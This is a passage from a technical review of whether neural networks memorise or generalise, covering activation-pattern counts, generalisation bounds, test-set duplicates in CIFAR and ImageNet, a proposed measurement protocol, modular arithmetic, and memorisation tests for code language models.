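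They present this as evidence against Morris and colleagues' account that a model begins to generalise once it has no room left to memorise. The two findings conflict less than it seems, because Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, whereas this study kept the data fixed and trained for up to a million steps. But the early steps are hard to reconcile with the idea that models strictly memorise first, because these models learned the categories while they still had plenty of spare capacity.

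## What the number of patterns can and cannot prove

The views differ first on whether a low count of occupied patterns is evidence of generalisation. We can show with a short argument that it is, if we fix the encoder before looking at the labels and give the readout only the code. Trained ReLU networks meet neither condition, so we need to know how much of the argument still holds without them.

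### Why shared codes make memorising hard

Suppose a fixed encoder maps 60,000 samples from ten classes to 30,000 codes, with two samples to each code. The readout is a table with one label per code, so both samples in a pair get the same answer. If every sample gets a random label, the two labels in a pair agree with probability 0.1. The table can get both right when they agree, but only one right when they differ. Its best possible accuracy is therefore about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

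If an encoder has only 600 codes, with 100 samples each, and the labels are random, the most common label within a code typically appears about 15 times. The best table from codes to labels therefore gets about 15% of the random labels right. If a table this small gets 95% of the real labels right, it can't have memorised them one by one, and the codes must carry information about the classes.

The argument fails if the readout also receives the neurons' outputs. The toy network uses those outputs to give B a different label from A and C, even though all three share a code. Image networks can separate far more inputs this way. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If enough neurons are on to pass all of them along, a linear readout can assign two labels in any combination to 3,073 photographs in general position, even if they all share one code.

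Bona-Pellissier and colleagues study one measure of this freedom, the batch functional dimension. It is the number of independent directions in which the outputs on a given set of samples can move when we change the weights slightly. They prove that, for almost all weights, the activation patterns determine it. For the six samples in the toy network, it is 5. The outputs for A, B, C and F can move independently, while D and E, which have every neuron off, can only move together. The samples occupy three patterns, so the pattern count understates how many outputs the network can adjust separately. On MNIST, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found that this dimension fell during training, and they suggest that it might lead to a bound on the generalisation gap.

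### How few codes limit the gap

For a readout that does receive only the code, we can turn the argument into a bound. With M possible codes and K classes, there are Kᴹ possible tables. For a single table chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the error on n independent training samples by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). But we choose the table after seeing the labels, so the bound has to hold for all tables at once. Lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, handle this by giving each candidate function a share of the allowed failure probability δ. If each table gets δ/Kᴹ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

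generalisation gap ≤ √[ (M ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

A table that makes no training errors gets a better guarantee. Notes from the Indian Institute of Science start from the fact that a table with a true error above ε labels all n samples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the same counting, a table with no training errors has a true error of at most (M ln K + ln(1/δ))/n.

These are the values for 60,000 samples, ten classes and δ = 0.05, if the samples are spread evenly over the codes:

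| Possible codes, M | Samples per code | Best accuracy on random labels | Bound on the gap | Bound on the error of a perfect table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2 | 55% | 0.76 | above 1 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 27% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 600 | 100 | 15% | 0.11 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 11% | 0.015 | 0.0004 |

With 600 codes, a table fitted to random labels gets 15% right in training and 10% on new samples. This gap of 0.05 is within the bound of 0.11. When there are as many codes as samples, the bound is above 1, which is too large to rule out any gap. This is the case for most of the image classifiers that He and colleagues measured.

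The bound depends on the number of possible activation patterns, and a fixed layer of 500 neurons that puts 60,000 training samples into 600 patterns could still produce vastly more. We can adapt the bound by choosing one training sample to represent each pattern that occurs and giving every other pattern a default label. We then have to count the ways of choosing 600 representatives from the 60,000 samples as well as the ways of labelling them. This raises the bound from 0.11 to about 0.20, which is still informative.

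Replacing the count with the entropy of the codes, roughly the average number of bits needed to record one, weakens the result much more. In *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) prove that low entropy helps when the codes are fixed, but the number of samples their bound requires grows exponentially with the entropy divided by the allowed error. They also show that a better proof could not remove this exponential growth. Suppose one code occurs 99% of the time and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over about 2⁹² others. The entropy is only one bit, but a table would need at least 2⁹¹ samples to contain half of the rare codes.

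### The table can hide in the encoder

Ordinary training adjusts the encoder using the same labels as the readout. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a simple problem with two equally common classes. The encoder maps each training input to its label, so the training samples occupy two codes and the training error is zero, but nothing restricts what the encoder does with other inputs. *Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology* (2024) describes a version in which the encoder maps every input outside the training set to the same wrong value.

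We can build such an encoder from ReLU neurons. The memorising network of Zhang and colleagues can output any chosen number for each training sample, so we make it output the sample's random label, numbered from 1 to 10. We then add a layer of nine neurons that switch on when this output exceeds 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, respectively. A sample labelled 1 switches on none of them, and a sample labelled 4 switches on the first three. In this last layer, 60,000 randomly labelled samples occupy ten codes, which gives a redundancy ratio of 0.9998.

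The readout is now a table with ten entries. If the encoder had been independent of the labels, the gap between training and test accuracy would almost certainly be at most 0.015. The actual gap is 0.90, because the network gets every training label right but only a tenth of new ones. All the memorised labels are in the hash function, and the table only translates codes into class names.

A count over all the layers would reveal that this network memorises, since every sample has its own code in the first layer. But networks with good test accuracy also usually have nearly one code per image when we count every neuron. So the count over the whole network is usually too high for the bound to be informative, and the count in the last layer can be low because of memorisation.

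Ordinary training can produce something close to this hidden table, because large networks also collapse when they fit random labels. Even with true labels, collapse on the training set doesn't determine how accurately a network classifies new inputs. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, ResNet-18 networks trained with three different optimisers all collapsed, but their test accuracies clearly differed.

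*Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) gives cases where the collapse is exact. It studies ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers and adds a penalty on large activations and large readout weights. Under certain conditions, the weights that minimise this penalised loss send all the training samples of a class to a single point. The class points there are at right angles to one another, and ReLU outputs can't be negative, so no neuron is on for two classes. The training samples of K classes therefore occupy exactly K patterns, unless the penalty is strong enough to drive every output to zero.

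This happens with two hidden layers whenever the first is wide enough. With one hidden layer, it depends on the number of inputs, the number of samples and how well separated the classes are. Hong and Ling then draw each class from a cloud of points around its own centre. Even if the training samples collapse perfectly, the network can generalise badly when the clouds are wide compared with the distances between their centres. A network can therefore generalise well or badly with the same number of patterns. Their result describes the best possible weights and does not show that gradient descent finds them.

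### Repairing the argument

Freezing the encoder and fitting a new table to fresh labelled samples makes the original bound apply again, because the encoder had no access to the new labels. With ten codes and 10,000 fresh samples, the gap is at most 0.036 with 95% probability. This method would also expose an encoder that had memorised random labels, because the new table would get only 11% or 12% of the fresh labels right.

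However, anyone with 10,000 fresh labels can measure the network's accuracy directly. Because the network is then a single fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error to within 0.012 of the measured error without any pattern count. The bound based on codes is more useful when we train a new readout on an encoder that was trained on other data, as in transfer learning.

Another way to fix the bound is to count the possible encoders as well as the tables. With E possible encoders, M ln K in the bound becomes M ln K + ln E. An encoder family that can hide any labelling of 60,000 samples has at least 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ members, so the bound on the gap is above 1.07. The bound no longer gives a false guarantee for the hidden table, but it gives no guarantee for most real networks either. For example, if we count every setting of a million 32-bit weights, the bound is about 13.6.

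Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, replace these counts with amounts of information. Earlier work had conjectured a bound that depended only on how much information the representation keeps about the input, and the hidden table refutes it when the encoder is trained on the same data. The main term in their corrected bound is

√{ [ I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S) ] / n }.

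I(X; Z | Y) is the information that the representation Z keeps about the input X beyond what the label Y gives. I(φ; S) is the information that the encoder φ contains about the training set S. For the hidden table, I(X; Z | Y) can be zero, but I(φ; S) is at least the roughly 199,000 bits needed to store 60,000 random labels. If the encoder is fixed independently of the training set, I(φ; S) is zero and a compressed representation is enough for a small generalisation gap.

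Kawaguchi and colleagues found that estimates of the two quantities together predicted the generalisation gap well in their experiments. This supports the idea behind counting codes, as long as the total includes the information the encoder holds about the training set, I(φ; S). But I(φ; S) is defined over repeated draws of the training set, so we can't calculate it from the codes of one trained network.

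Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggested a further repair, which is to train the encoder without labels. It can then reuse the same training images, because it can't store labels it never receives. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, proved a bound for this case. They imagine replacing a small fraction η of the labels with random ones, and measure all accuracies against the original labels. The generalisation gap is then at most the sum of three parts:

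- The robustness gap is the training accuracy lost because of the noise.
- The rationality gap is how much better the classifier does on training samples with wrong labels than on new samples.
- The memorisation gap is the accuracy on the whole training set minus the accuracy on the wrongly labelled samples.

The memorisation gap is at most √(C/2n)/η, where C is the complexity of the readout. This bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the encoder. For a table with ten entries and η = 0.05, it is about 0.3, much weaker than the 0.015 for a fixed encoder. The theorem doesn't bound the other two parts. They were small in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but a method could still generalise badly if they are large.

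### What it means if almost every sample is alone

The implication is clearer when there are nearly as many patterns as training samples. If almost every training sample has its own pattern, a new input will probably have a pattern that no training sample has, and exact lookup will find no match.

The missing mass is the probability that a new input has an unseen code. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the share of samples whose code no other sample shares. The reasoning is that each sample can be removed in turn and treated as a new input. If its code doesn't appear among the remaining samples, it counts as unseen.

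*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most 0.6179/n in the worst case. For 60,000 samples, this is a typical error of about 0.003. *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* (McAllester and Ortiz, 2003) proves that the missing mass also varies little from one training set to another, for any distribution of codes. A version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, for a sample of this size, the missing mass has at most a 1 in 400 chance of being more than 0.01 above its average.

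If the redundancy ratio is 0.005, at most twice that share of the samples, or 1%, can share a code with another sample, so at least 99% have a unique code. Exact lookup would then find no match for about 99% of new inputs. If it guessed among ten classes in those cases, its overall accuracy would be at most about 11%. So when k-NN on such codes classifies 99% of new digits correctly, it must be relying on the distances between codes. The network itself might also use the sizes of the neurons' outputs, which the codes leave out.

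The estimate assumes that the stored codes and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. Even if the samples are, their codes may not be, because the encoder was trained on only some of the samples. Suppose the encoder is the hidden table, which gives the training samples ten codes and every other input an eleventh. If each of the ten codes is shared by at least two training samples, the estimated missing mass is 0, but the true value is 1.

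Held-out images avoid this problem because they did not influence the encoder. He and colleagues found almost no shared codes among test images either. The estimate therefore correctly describes a table filled with test images. For a table filled with training images, it is safer to count directly how many test images have a code that also occurs among the training images.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends the estimate to near matches. The share of samples that have no other sample within a chosen distance r estimates the probability that a new input will be further than r from every stored sample. For n independent samples, the typical error is at most √(7/n), or about 0.011 when n is 60,000. One of the paper's examples is a DNA sequence that differs from all known ones in more than a fixed number of positions. The number of positions that differ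 is the Hamming distance, which we also use for codes.

In the toy network, F is the only one of the six samples whose code no other sample shares. Its code, 010, differs from 000 by one bit, so at r = 1 every sample has a neighbour. Six samples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation on thousands of held-out codes would show how large r must be for nearly every new input to have a neighbour. The calculation doesn't use labels, so we can't learn from it whether the neighbours belong to the right class.

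### Every combination occurs

Few and many patterns can each go with good or bad generalisation:

| | Generalises | Does not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Few patterns | Hong and Ling's collapsed network when the classes are well separated | The ten-code network that stores random labels |
| Many patterns | He and colleagues' convolutional networks on MNIST | The memorising network of Zhang and colleagues, with one pattern per sample |

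The two networks in the right-hand column are artificial constructions, so they show what is possible, not what training usually does. But both rows also have realistic failures. Collapse on random labels comes close to the case with few patterns, and He and colleagues' narrowest MLPs had high redundancy ratios and codes that classified digits poorly. Untrained networks are an example of the case with many patterns.

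Neural activation coding is designed to give images different codes. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* argues that a good encoder should use as many codes as possible, because a linear readout can apply only one affine function to images that share a code.

The encoder trains without labels. It turns an image into a 128-bit code, and each bit then flips with probability p. The training objective favours codes that still identify the image among the others after the flips, which pushes the codes of different images apart. The encoder must also predict the code of one altered copy of an image, such as a differently cropped or coloured version, from another copy, so copies of the same image get similar codes.

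With a linear readout on the encoder's representation, neural activation coding reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% for SimCLR, another method that learns from altered copies. On ImageNet, it was slightly behind SimCLR, at 65.0% against 66.6%. It was better at using the Hamming distance between codes to find CIFAR-10 images of the same class. Its mean average precision, a standard score for ranked search results, was 40.5%, compared with 34.2% for codes from SimCLR.

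These results show that an encoder can learn useful features while being trained to produce more distinct codes, but not that the number of codes is responsible, because a random layer can also give nearly every image its own code. The encoder learns from the altered copies which differences to ignore, and SimCLR does almost as well with the same kind of alterations. The best amount of noise also depended on the task, with a flip probability of 0.1 working best for the linear readout and 0.4 for searching by code.

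### Diversity of neuron activity

In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) measure the diversity of neurons' activity instead of counting codes. They sort each neuron's outputs over many inputs into bins and calculate the entropy, which is high if the neuron responds differently to different inputs. They also calculate the mutual information between pairs of neurons, which is high if one neuron's output reveals a lot about the other's.

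They compared two ways of failing to generalise. In one experiment, they coloured MNIST digits so that the colour nearly always predicted the label in the training data, but not in the validation data. Networks that relied on this shortcut had low entropy and high mutual information. In another, they shuffled some of the MNIST labels, so that the network had to memorise individual images. Entropy then rose and mutual information fell. Networks that failed to generalise could therefore have low or high diversity, depending on whether they had relied on a shortcut or memorised images.

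Even when a low pattern count reflects a feature that the training samples share, that feature may be useful only for data from the same source. A network that relies on the colour shortcut would do well on held-out digits with the same colouring, and fail only when the colours no longer match the labels.

The result for shuffled labels and the collapse of networks trained on random labels can both hold, because they concern different images. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov measured activity on validation images, while the collapse concerns training images. A network can group its training images by their random labels and still respond to new images in many different ways. Someone who counted patterns only on the training set could easily find few and miss this variety.

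Within one type of network, ranking models by average entropy or by average mutual information agreed perfectly with ranking them by validation accuracy, on both coloured and shuffled MNIST. Agreement was weaker in a more natural test, predicting people's occupations from short biographies, where the rank correlations with three measures of gender bias ranged from 0.07 to 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement).

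The values of these measures vary with network size, so no fixed level of entropy separates memorising from generalising. To interpret a difference between two networks, we need to know either that one of them generalises well or which kind of memorisation to expect.

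## Tests on held-out data that separate the readings

Neither the number of patterns nor the diversity of neuron activity shows whether a network has memorised its training data, so we have to look at how it handles new inputs. The obvious test is accuracy on held-out data. A network that did exact lookup on its inputs would have to guess on every new image, and would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Good convolutional networks get more than 95%, so they don't work by exact lookup.

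High held-out accuracy rules out exact lookup, but we would expect it under all the other views. A network that stores labels and applies them to similar inputs should do well wherever new images resemble training images, as k-NN does on MNIST. A network should also do well if fitting wrong labels does little harm, or if training has brought each class together. If the test set contains copies of training images, high accuracy is weaker evidence against exact lookup, because a lookup table gets those copies right.

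### Copies in the test set

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for such copies in the CIFAR collections. They used a small convolutional network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. In CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had a copy or near-copy in the training set, as did 891 in CIFAR-100. Their headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also include copies within the test set. A ResNet-110 misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 copies, compared with 5.3% of the full test set. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 2.9% of the copies, compared with 26.1% of the full test set.

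They then replaced the copies with new images from the same source. Averaged over six networks, the error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. (The 9% to 14% in their abstract is the rise relative to the original error rate.) Even these increases probably overstate the effect of the copies, because the replacements seem to have been harder than average. On CIFAR-10, replacing 325 images added 51 errors for the ResNet-110, so it got at least 16% of the replacements wrong, compared with only about 5% of the original test images that had no copy in the training set.

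*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) used a looser standard and counted about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these images right, but the images make up only 8% of the test set and can account for a difference of at most one percentage point.

The effect can be much larger in malware classification, where some security researchers turn the bytes of a malicious program into a greyscale image and train an image classifier to recognise the program's family. Larson and Leach (2026) checked ten collections of these images in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*. In the worst case, 50.6% of the test images had a copy or near-copy in the training set. After they removed the copies and retrained, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of the seven collections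 they could test this way. Adding more copies to a training set didn't improve accuracy, so the smaller training sets didn't cause the fall.

The makers of these collections had often removed duplicate files, but two different files can produce the same image. In one collection with no duplicate files, 14.9% of the test images matched a training image pixel for pixel. Anyone checking for copies should therefore compare the samples as the network receives them.

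Copies can also lower accuracy if their labels differ. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images also appear in the training set, all under different labels. Removing them raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, from 85.56% to 86.51%. These figures imply that it gave only about 27% of the 797 images their validation label. OpenCLIP, which matches images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels, did so for about 44%, although its overall accuracy was slightly lower. This is what we would expect if EfficientNetV2 had memorised some of the conflicting training labels.

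### Freshly collected test sets

Another check is to collect a new test set by the original method. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet ones. For example, the accuracy of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% to 85.2%.

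One possible cause of the lower accuracy on the new test sets is that researchers had spent a decade choosing their settings by results on the old ones, which leaked information about those images into the networks. If so, the newest networks should have gained little on new images, since they came after the most tuning. But each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. Accuracy rose when they chose images that more annotators had matched to the class name. Average ImageNet accuracy was 11.8 points below the original with one selection method, 3.2 below with a stricter one, and 2.1 above with the strictest.

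Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that most of the ImageNet drop came from the way Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones. Recht and colleagues had estimated how often annotators accept each image's label, and chose new images with the same estimated rates as the originals. But with only about ten annotators per image, some unclear images get a high rate by chance. This happened more often with the new images, because they came from an unfiltered pool that contained many unclear images. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image, the acceptance rate averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

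A drop in accuracy on a new test set is poor evidence of rote memorisation. One of the models that Recht and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 used random features, which don't depend on the labels, and its accuracy still fell by 12.5 points.

### A protocol for the codes

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network uses its codes as exact keys or as positions in a space. The following protocol would test this, with MNIST as the example.

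1. Train on 50,000 of the 60,000 training images and set the other 10,000 aside as fresh samples. Use the official 10,000 test images for testing, after removing any that duplicate one of the 60,000.
2. Prepare three networks with the same architecture and starting weights. Train one on the true labels and one on shuffled labels, each until it fits its training set. Leave the third untrained. Repeat everything from several random starts.
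3. Decide which neurons belong to the code before looking at any results. Use each hidden layer separately, then all of them together.
4. Run the 50,000 training images through each network and store every code that occurs, along with the true classes of the images that produced it.
5. Count a test image as a hit if its code is among the stored ones and as a miss if it isn't. Report the share of hits, and the network's accuracy on hits and on misses.
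6. For each test image, find the nearest stored code in Hamming distance. Group the test images by this distance. In each group, compare the network's accuracy with the accuracy of simply copying the class stored under the nearest code.
7. Freeze the encoder and fit a new linear readout to the codes of the fresh samples, using their true labels. Measure its accuracy on the test images with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 fresh samples.

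The first three columns of results show what to expect from the network trained on true labels, depending on how it works. "Fixed similarity" means that the network applies stored labels to similar inputs, but training has not improved how it measures similarity.

| Measurement | Exact lookup | Fixed similarity | Learned representation | Shuffled-label control | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
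| Network's accuracy on hits | High | High | High | Chance | Chance |
| Network's accuracy on misses | Chance | High near stored codes, then falling | High, falling slowly | Chance | Chance |
| Copying the nearest code's class, misses only | Chance | Like the untrained control | Better than the untrained control | Above chance, mainly in early layers | Above chance |
| New readout | Chance | Like the untrained control | Much better than the untrained control | Better in early layers than in late ones | Above chance |

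The harmless-interpolation view has no column because it concerns the function the whole network computes, whatever its codes look like. We can test it by giving a tenth of the training images wrong labels. If fitting these labels does little harm, the extra errors should be confined to test images very close to a mislabelled training image; otherwise, they should spread further.

The share of hits is hard to interpret without the accuracy on them. The ten-code network that stores random labels could send most new images to a stored code and still label them no better than chance. When codes cover the whole network, the Good–Turing argument implies hardly any hits, so step 5 is mainly useful for the last hidden layer. If only 100 of the 10,000 test images are hits, an accuracy of 95% on them has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

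A more serious problem with step 6 is that images with unusual codes are often unusual images, and any classifier might do worse on them. A fall in accuracy with distance would then show only that some digits are hard to read. To check, we can measure the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the codes, such as logistic regression on the pixels, on the same groups of test images. If its accuracy falls just as steeply, the distance adds no information beyond how hard the images are to classify. Retraining without the nearest training image, as in the leave-one-out memorisation score, would be a more direct check, but it takes far more computing.

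Hamming distance also counts every neuron equally. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proves that if two codes differ in one neuron, the linear maps of their regions differ by a matrix of rank one, so the change affects the output through a single weighted sum of the inputs. In the toy network, the output's slopes are 2 and −1 in region 111 and 1 and −2 in region 110. The difference, 1 and 1, is the third neuron's input weights times its readout weight. If the readout weight were 100, each slope would differ by 100, but the Hamming distance would still be 1.

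Researchers have carried out parts of this protocol. He et al. measured the overall accuracy of k-NN and logistic regression on the codes. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built a safety monitor that stores the training patterns and gives a warning when a new input's pattern is not within a chosen Hamming distance of any of them. The warnings caught a significant share of the misclassified test inputs, with few false alarms. That fits storage by similarity, but it would also happen if unusual inputs were harder to classify. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) treats activation regions as the units of a network and relates accuracy to the density of training samples.

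We know of no published study that reports accuracy separately for exact hits and misses, or plots accuracy against Hamming distance for a network trained on fully shuffled labels. We also know of none that fits a new readout to activation codes using samples the encoder never saw, with both controls. Our search was brief, so such studies may well exist. The experiments need little compute, and a small MLP on MNIST would be enough for a first version.

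### Questions that similarity cannot answer

Even the complete protocol might not distinguish a learned rule from k-NN with a learned distance, since the two usually agree on test images. We can distinguish them better by choosing test images whose nearest training samples have a different label.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes between ordinary tests, whose items come from the same source as the training items, and tests that exclude any item too similar to a training item. Modular addition is a stricter test still, in which the task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The experimenter holds out some of the 12,769 possible questions.

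In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, the training set contained half of the questions. The network received each number as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1, so all pairs of different numbers were equally far apart. For the test question 5 + 7, the nearest training questions are the roughly 112 with 5 in first place or 7 in second place. All of them have the wrong answer, because changing one of the numbers always changes the remainder. With any ordinary k, k-NN on the inputs would therefore score 0%, while exact lookup would do no better than guessing, which is expected to score 0.9%.

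A lookup table that ignores the order of the numbers can still answer some held-out addition questions, such as 5 + 7 when 7 + 5 is in the training set. If the training set is a random half of the questions, such a table would get about half of the test questions right, so a score far above 50% would rule it out. We can also close this loophole by keeping both orders of a question in the same set, or by using subtraction, where reversing the numbers usually changes the answer.

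Networks often pass this test only through grokking, the delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues described in 2022. If we tested such a network soon after it reached 100% training accuracy, we would conclude that it had only memorised, but it would pass much later with the same training accuracy. So we need to repeat the test throughout training.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) and later researchers worked out algorithms that trained networks use for this task. The version for a network with one hidden layer is easiest to follow if its neurons square their input, because in that case there is an exact solution. Each neuron has a frequency ω, and its weights for the two numbers a and b and for each possible answer c follow three waves:

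cos A, where A = 2πωa/113 + α,
cos B, where B = 2πωb/113 + β,
cos C, where C = 2πωc/113 + γ.

The starting points of the waves satisfy α + β = γ. The neuron adds (cos A + cos B)² · cos C to the score for answer c. Expanding the square gives a term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying cos(A + B) by cos C then gives, among other terms,

½ cos(A + B − C) = ½ cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113).

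The starting points cancel in this term, so it is largest when c is the correct answer, whatever a and b are. The other terms still contain the starting points, so those terms cancel out when added over many neurons whose waves start in different places. If all 56 frequencies contribute equally, the cosines add up to 56 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer, whether or not the question was in the training set.

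The ReLU networks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* came close to this solution, so keeping only each neuron's dominant frequency recovered the rule despite the wrong labels. The remaining frequencies alone largely reproduced the memorised wrong labels and helped little with new questions.

In another of its experiments, the researchers replaced each ReLU after training with its mirror image, max(−z, 0), and left the weights unchanged. Neurons that had been on for a question were now off, and vice versa, which flipped every bit in every code. The number of occupied patterns and the Hamming distances between them stayed the same. But the network did as well or better on new questions, and it reproduced fewer of the memorised wrong labels. So in these networks, the same arrangement of codes is compatible with different amounts of memorisation.

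The researchers also tried to divide the neurons into a group that carries the rule and a group that stores the wrong labels, without using what they knew about frequencies. They ranked neurons by strength, which is the largest effect a neuron could have on the output:

strength = (largest output weight) × ReLU(largest weight for a + largest weight for b),

where "largest" means largest in absolute value. Starting from the strongest, they kept as many neurons as gave the best accuracy on a validation set with correct labels. Starting from the weakest, they looked for the smallest group that could reproduce the wrong labels. In wide enough networks, the two groups did not overlap.

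This division by neuron is real but incomplete. Filtering the frequencies of the first group worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the weaker neurons also carried part of the rule. Removing the "memorising" neurons would therefore remove some of the rule too.

Photographs have no exact rule like this, so the test is hard to apply to them. One could hold out a combination, such as every red 7, and train on other red digits and on 7s in other colours. A held-out red 7 might then be closer in pixels to a red 1 than to a blue 7, though we would have to check this for each test image.

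### Slightly altered training images

We can also test on altered copies of the training samples instead of new samples. Chaibub Neto proposed this in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and called a set of such copies a shared structure validation set. He shuffled 5% or 10% of the pixels in each training image, so that the altered image still resembled the original.

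He trained a network on the real labels in the usual way and recorded 16 features from its last hidden layer, for both the original and the altered images. He then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to the features of the originals and tested it on the altered images. He repeated this 100 times with shuffled labels. A forest fitted to shuffled labels can label an altered image correctly only if the features identify which training image it came from. The method therefore gives four possible results:

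| Forests fitted to shuffled labels | Forest fitted to real labels | Chaibub Neto's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Higher still | Learned and memorised |
| Above chance | In the same range | Memorised only |
| At chance | Above chance | Learned only |
| At chance | At chance | Neither |

He tested six networks on telling pullovers from coats in Fashion-MNIST, with 2,000 training images. All of them learned and memorised. Dropout reduced memorisation, and so did adding layers to the MLPs. The convolutional networks seemed to memorise more than the MLPs but did better on new images. In most of the networks, memorisation rose during the first few hundred epochs and then slowly declined. The amount measured depends on how many pixels the experimenter shuffles, so we can use it to compare networks but not to say how much any one network has memorised.

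The word "learned" is misleading here, because Chaibub Neto uses it for finding patterns connected with the training labels, whether or not those patterns exist in new data. When he replaced the images with random noise, the networks still qualified as having learned by his method, although their accuracy on new noise stayed at 50% because there was no pattern to find. They had memorised the labels, and the forest fitted to real labels did well because the features recorded those labels.

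The method measures memorisation as information about individual images beyond their labels. When a layer collapses so far that only the label is left, this information disappears, so measured memorisation falls even if the network has stored every label by rote. The ten-code network would count as having learned without memorising if it gave altered images the same codes as the originals. The test is therefore useful only together with accuracy on new images.

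### Tests for language models

Held-out tests are harder to run on language models because outsiders often don't know what was in the training set. Researchers can instead change a question slightly and see whether the answer gets worse. It should get much worse if the model has memorised the exact text, but change little if the model has learned how to solve the problem.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, did this with eight open models for writing code and 19 sets of test problems. The models have 7 to 33 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. For problems stated in English, they wrote five increasingly different paraphrases. For problems that consisted of code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables. They asked each model for three answers to each version. Their sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance from one version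 to the next.

StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most of the code-writing sets. StarCoder's training data included APPS, which is independent evidence of memorisation. But the data also included CodeContest, another test set, and StarCoder's score on APPS stood out from its scores on the rest. Either the model had not memorised CodeContest in the same way, or the test did not detect it.

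Djiré and colleagues found some scores surprisingly low. Many researchers had suspected that Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects, was in the models' training data. Yet models scored 0.2 to 0.4 on it, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-repair sets. Every model scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their fixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from this material.

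They also caution that a model that saw many slightly different copies of a problem in training may tolerate small changes to that problem without being able to solve others like it. The test can't distinguish this storage by similarity from a learned rule. A low score could also come from a model that does equally badly on every version, since its performance has no room to drop. High scores are also ambiguous, because a model with a weak grasp of a problem might fail on a new wording even if it had never seen the original.

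Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott used an artificial language for their small models. This avoids these difficulties because the language's grammar determines the fewest bits a sentence can take without memorisation. Nobody can calculate that minimum for real code. The closest substitute is a set of problems written after a model's training ended, and it has to be replaced regularly. For example, LBPP, one of the 19 sets, has 161 Python problems that were new in July 2024, but any model trained since then may have been trained on them.
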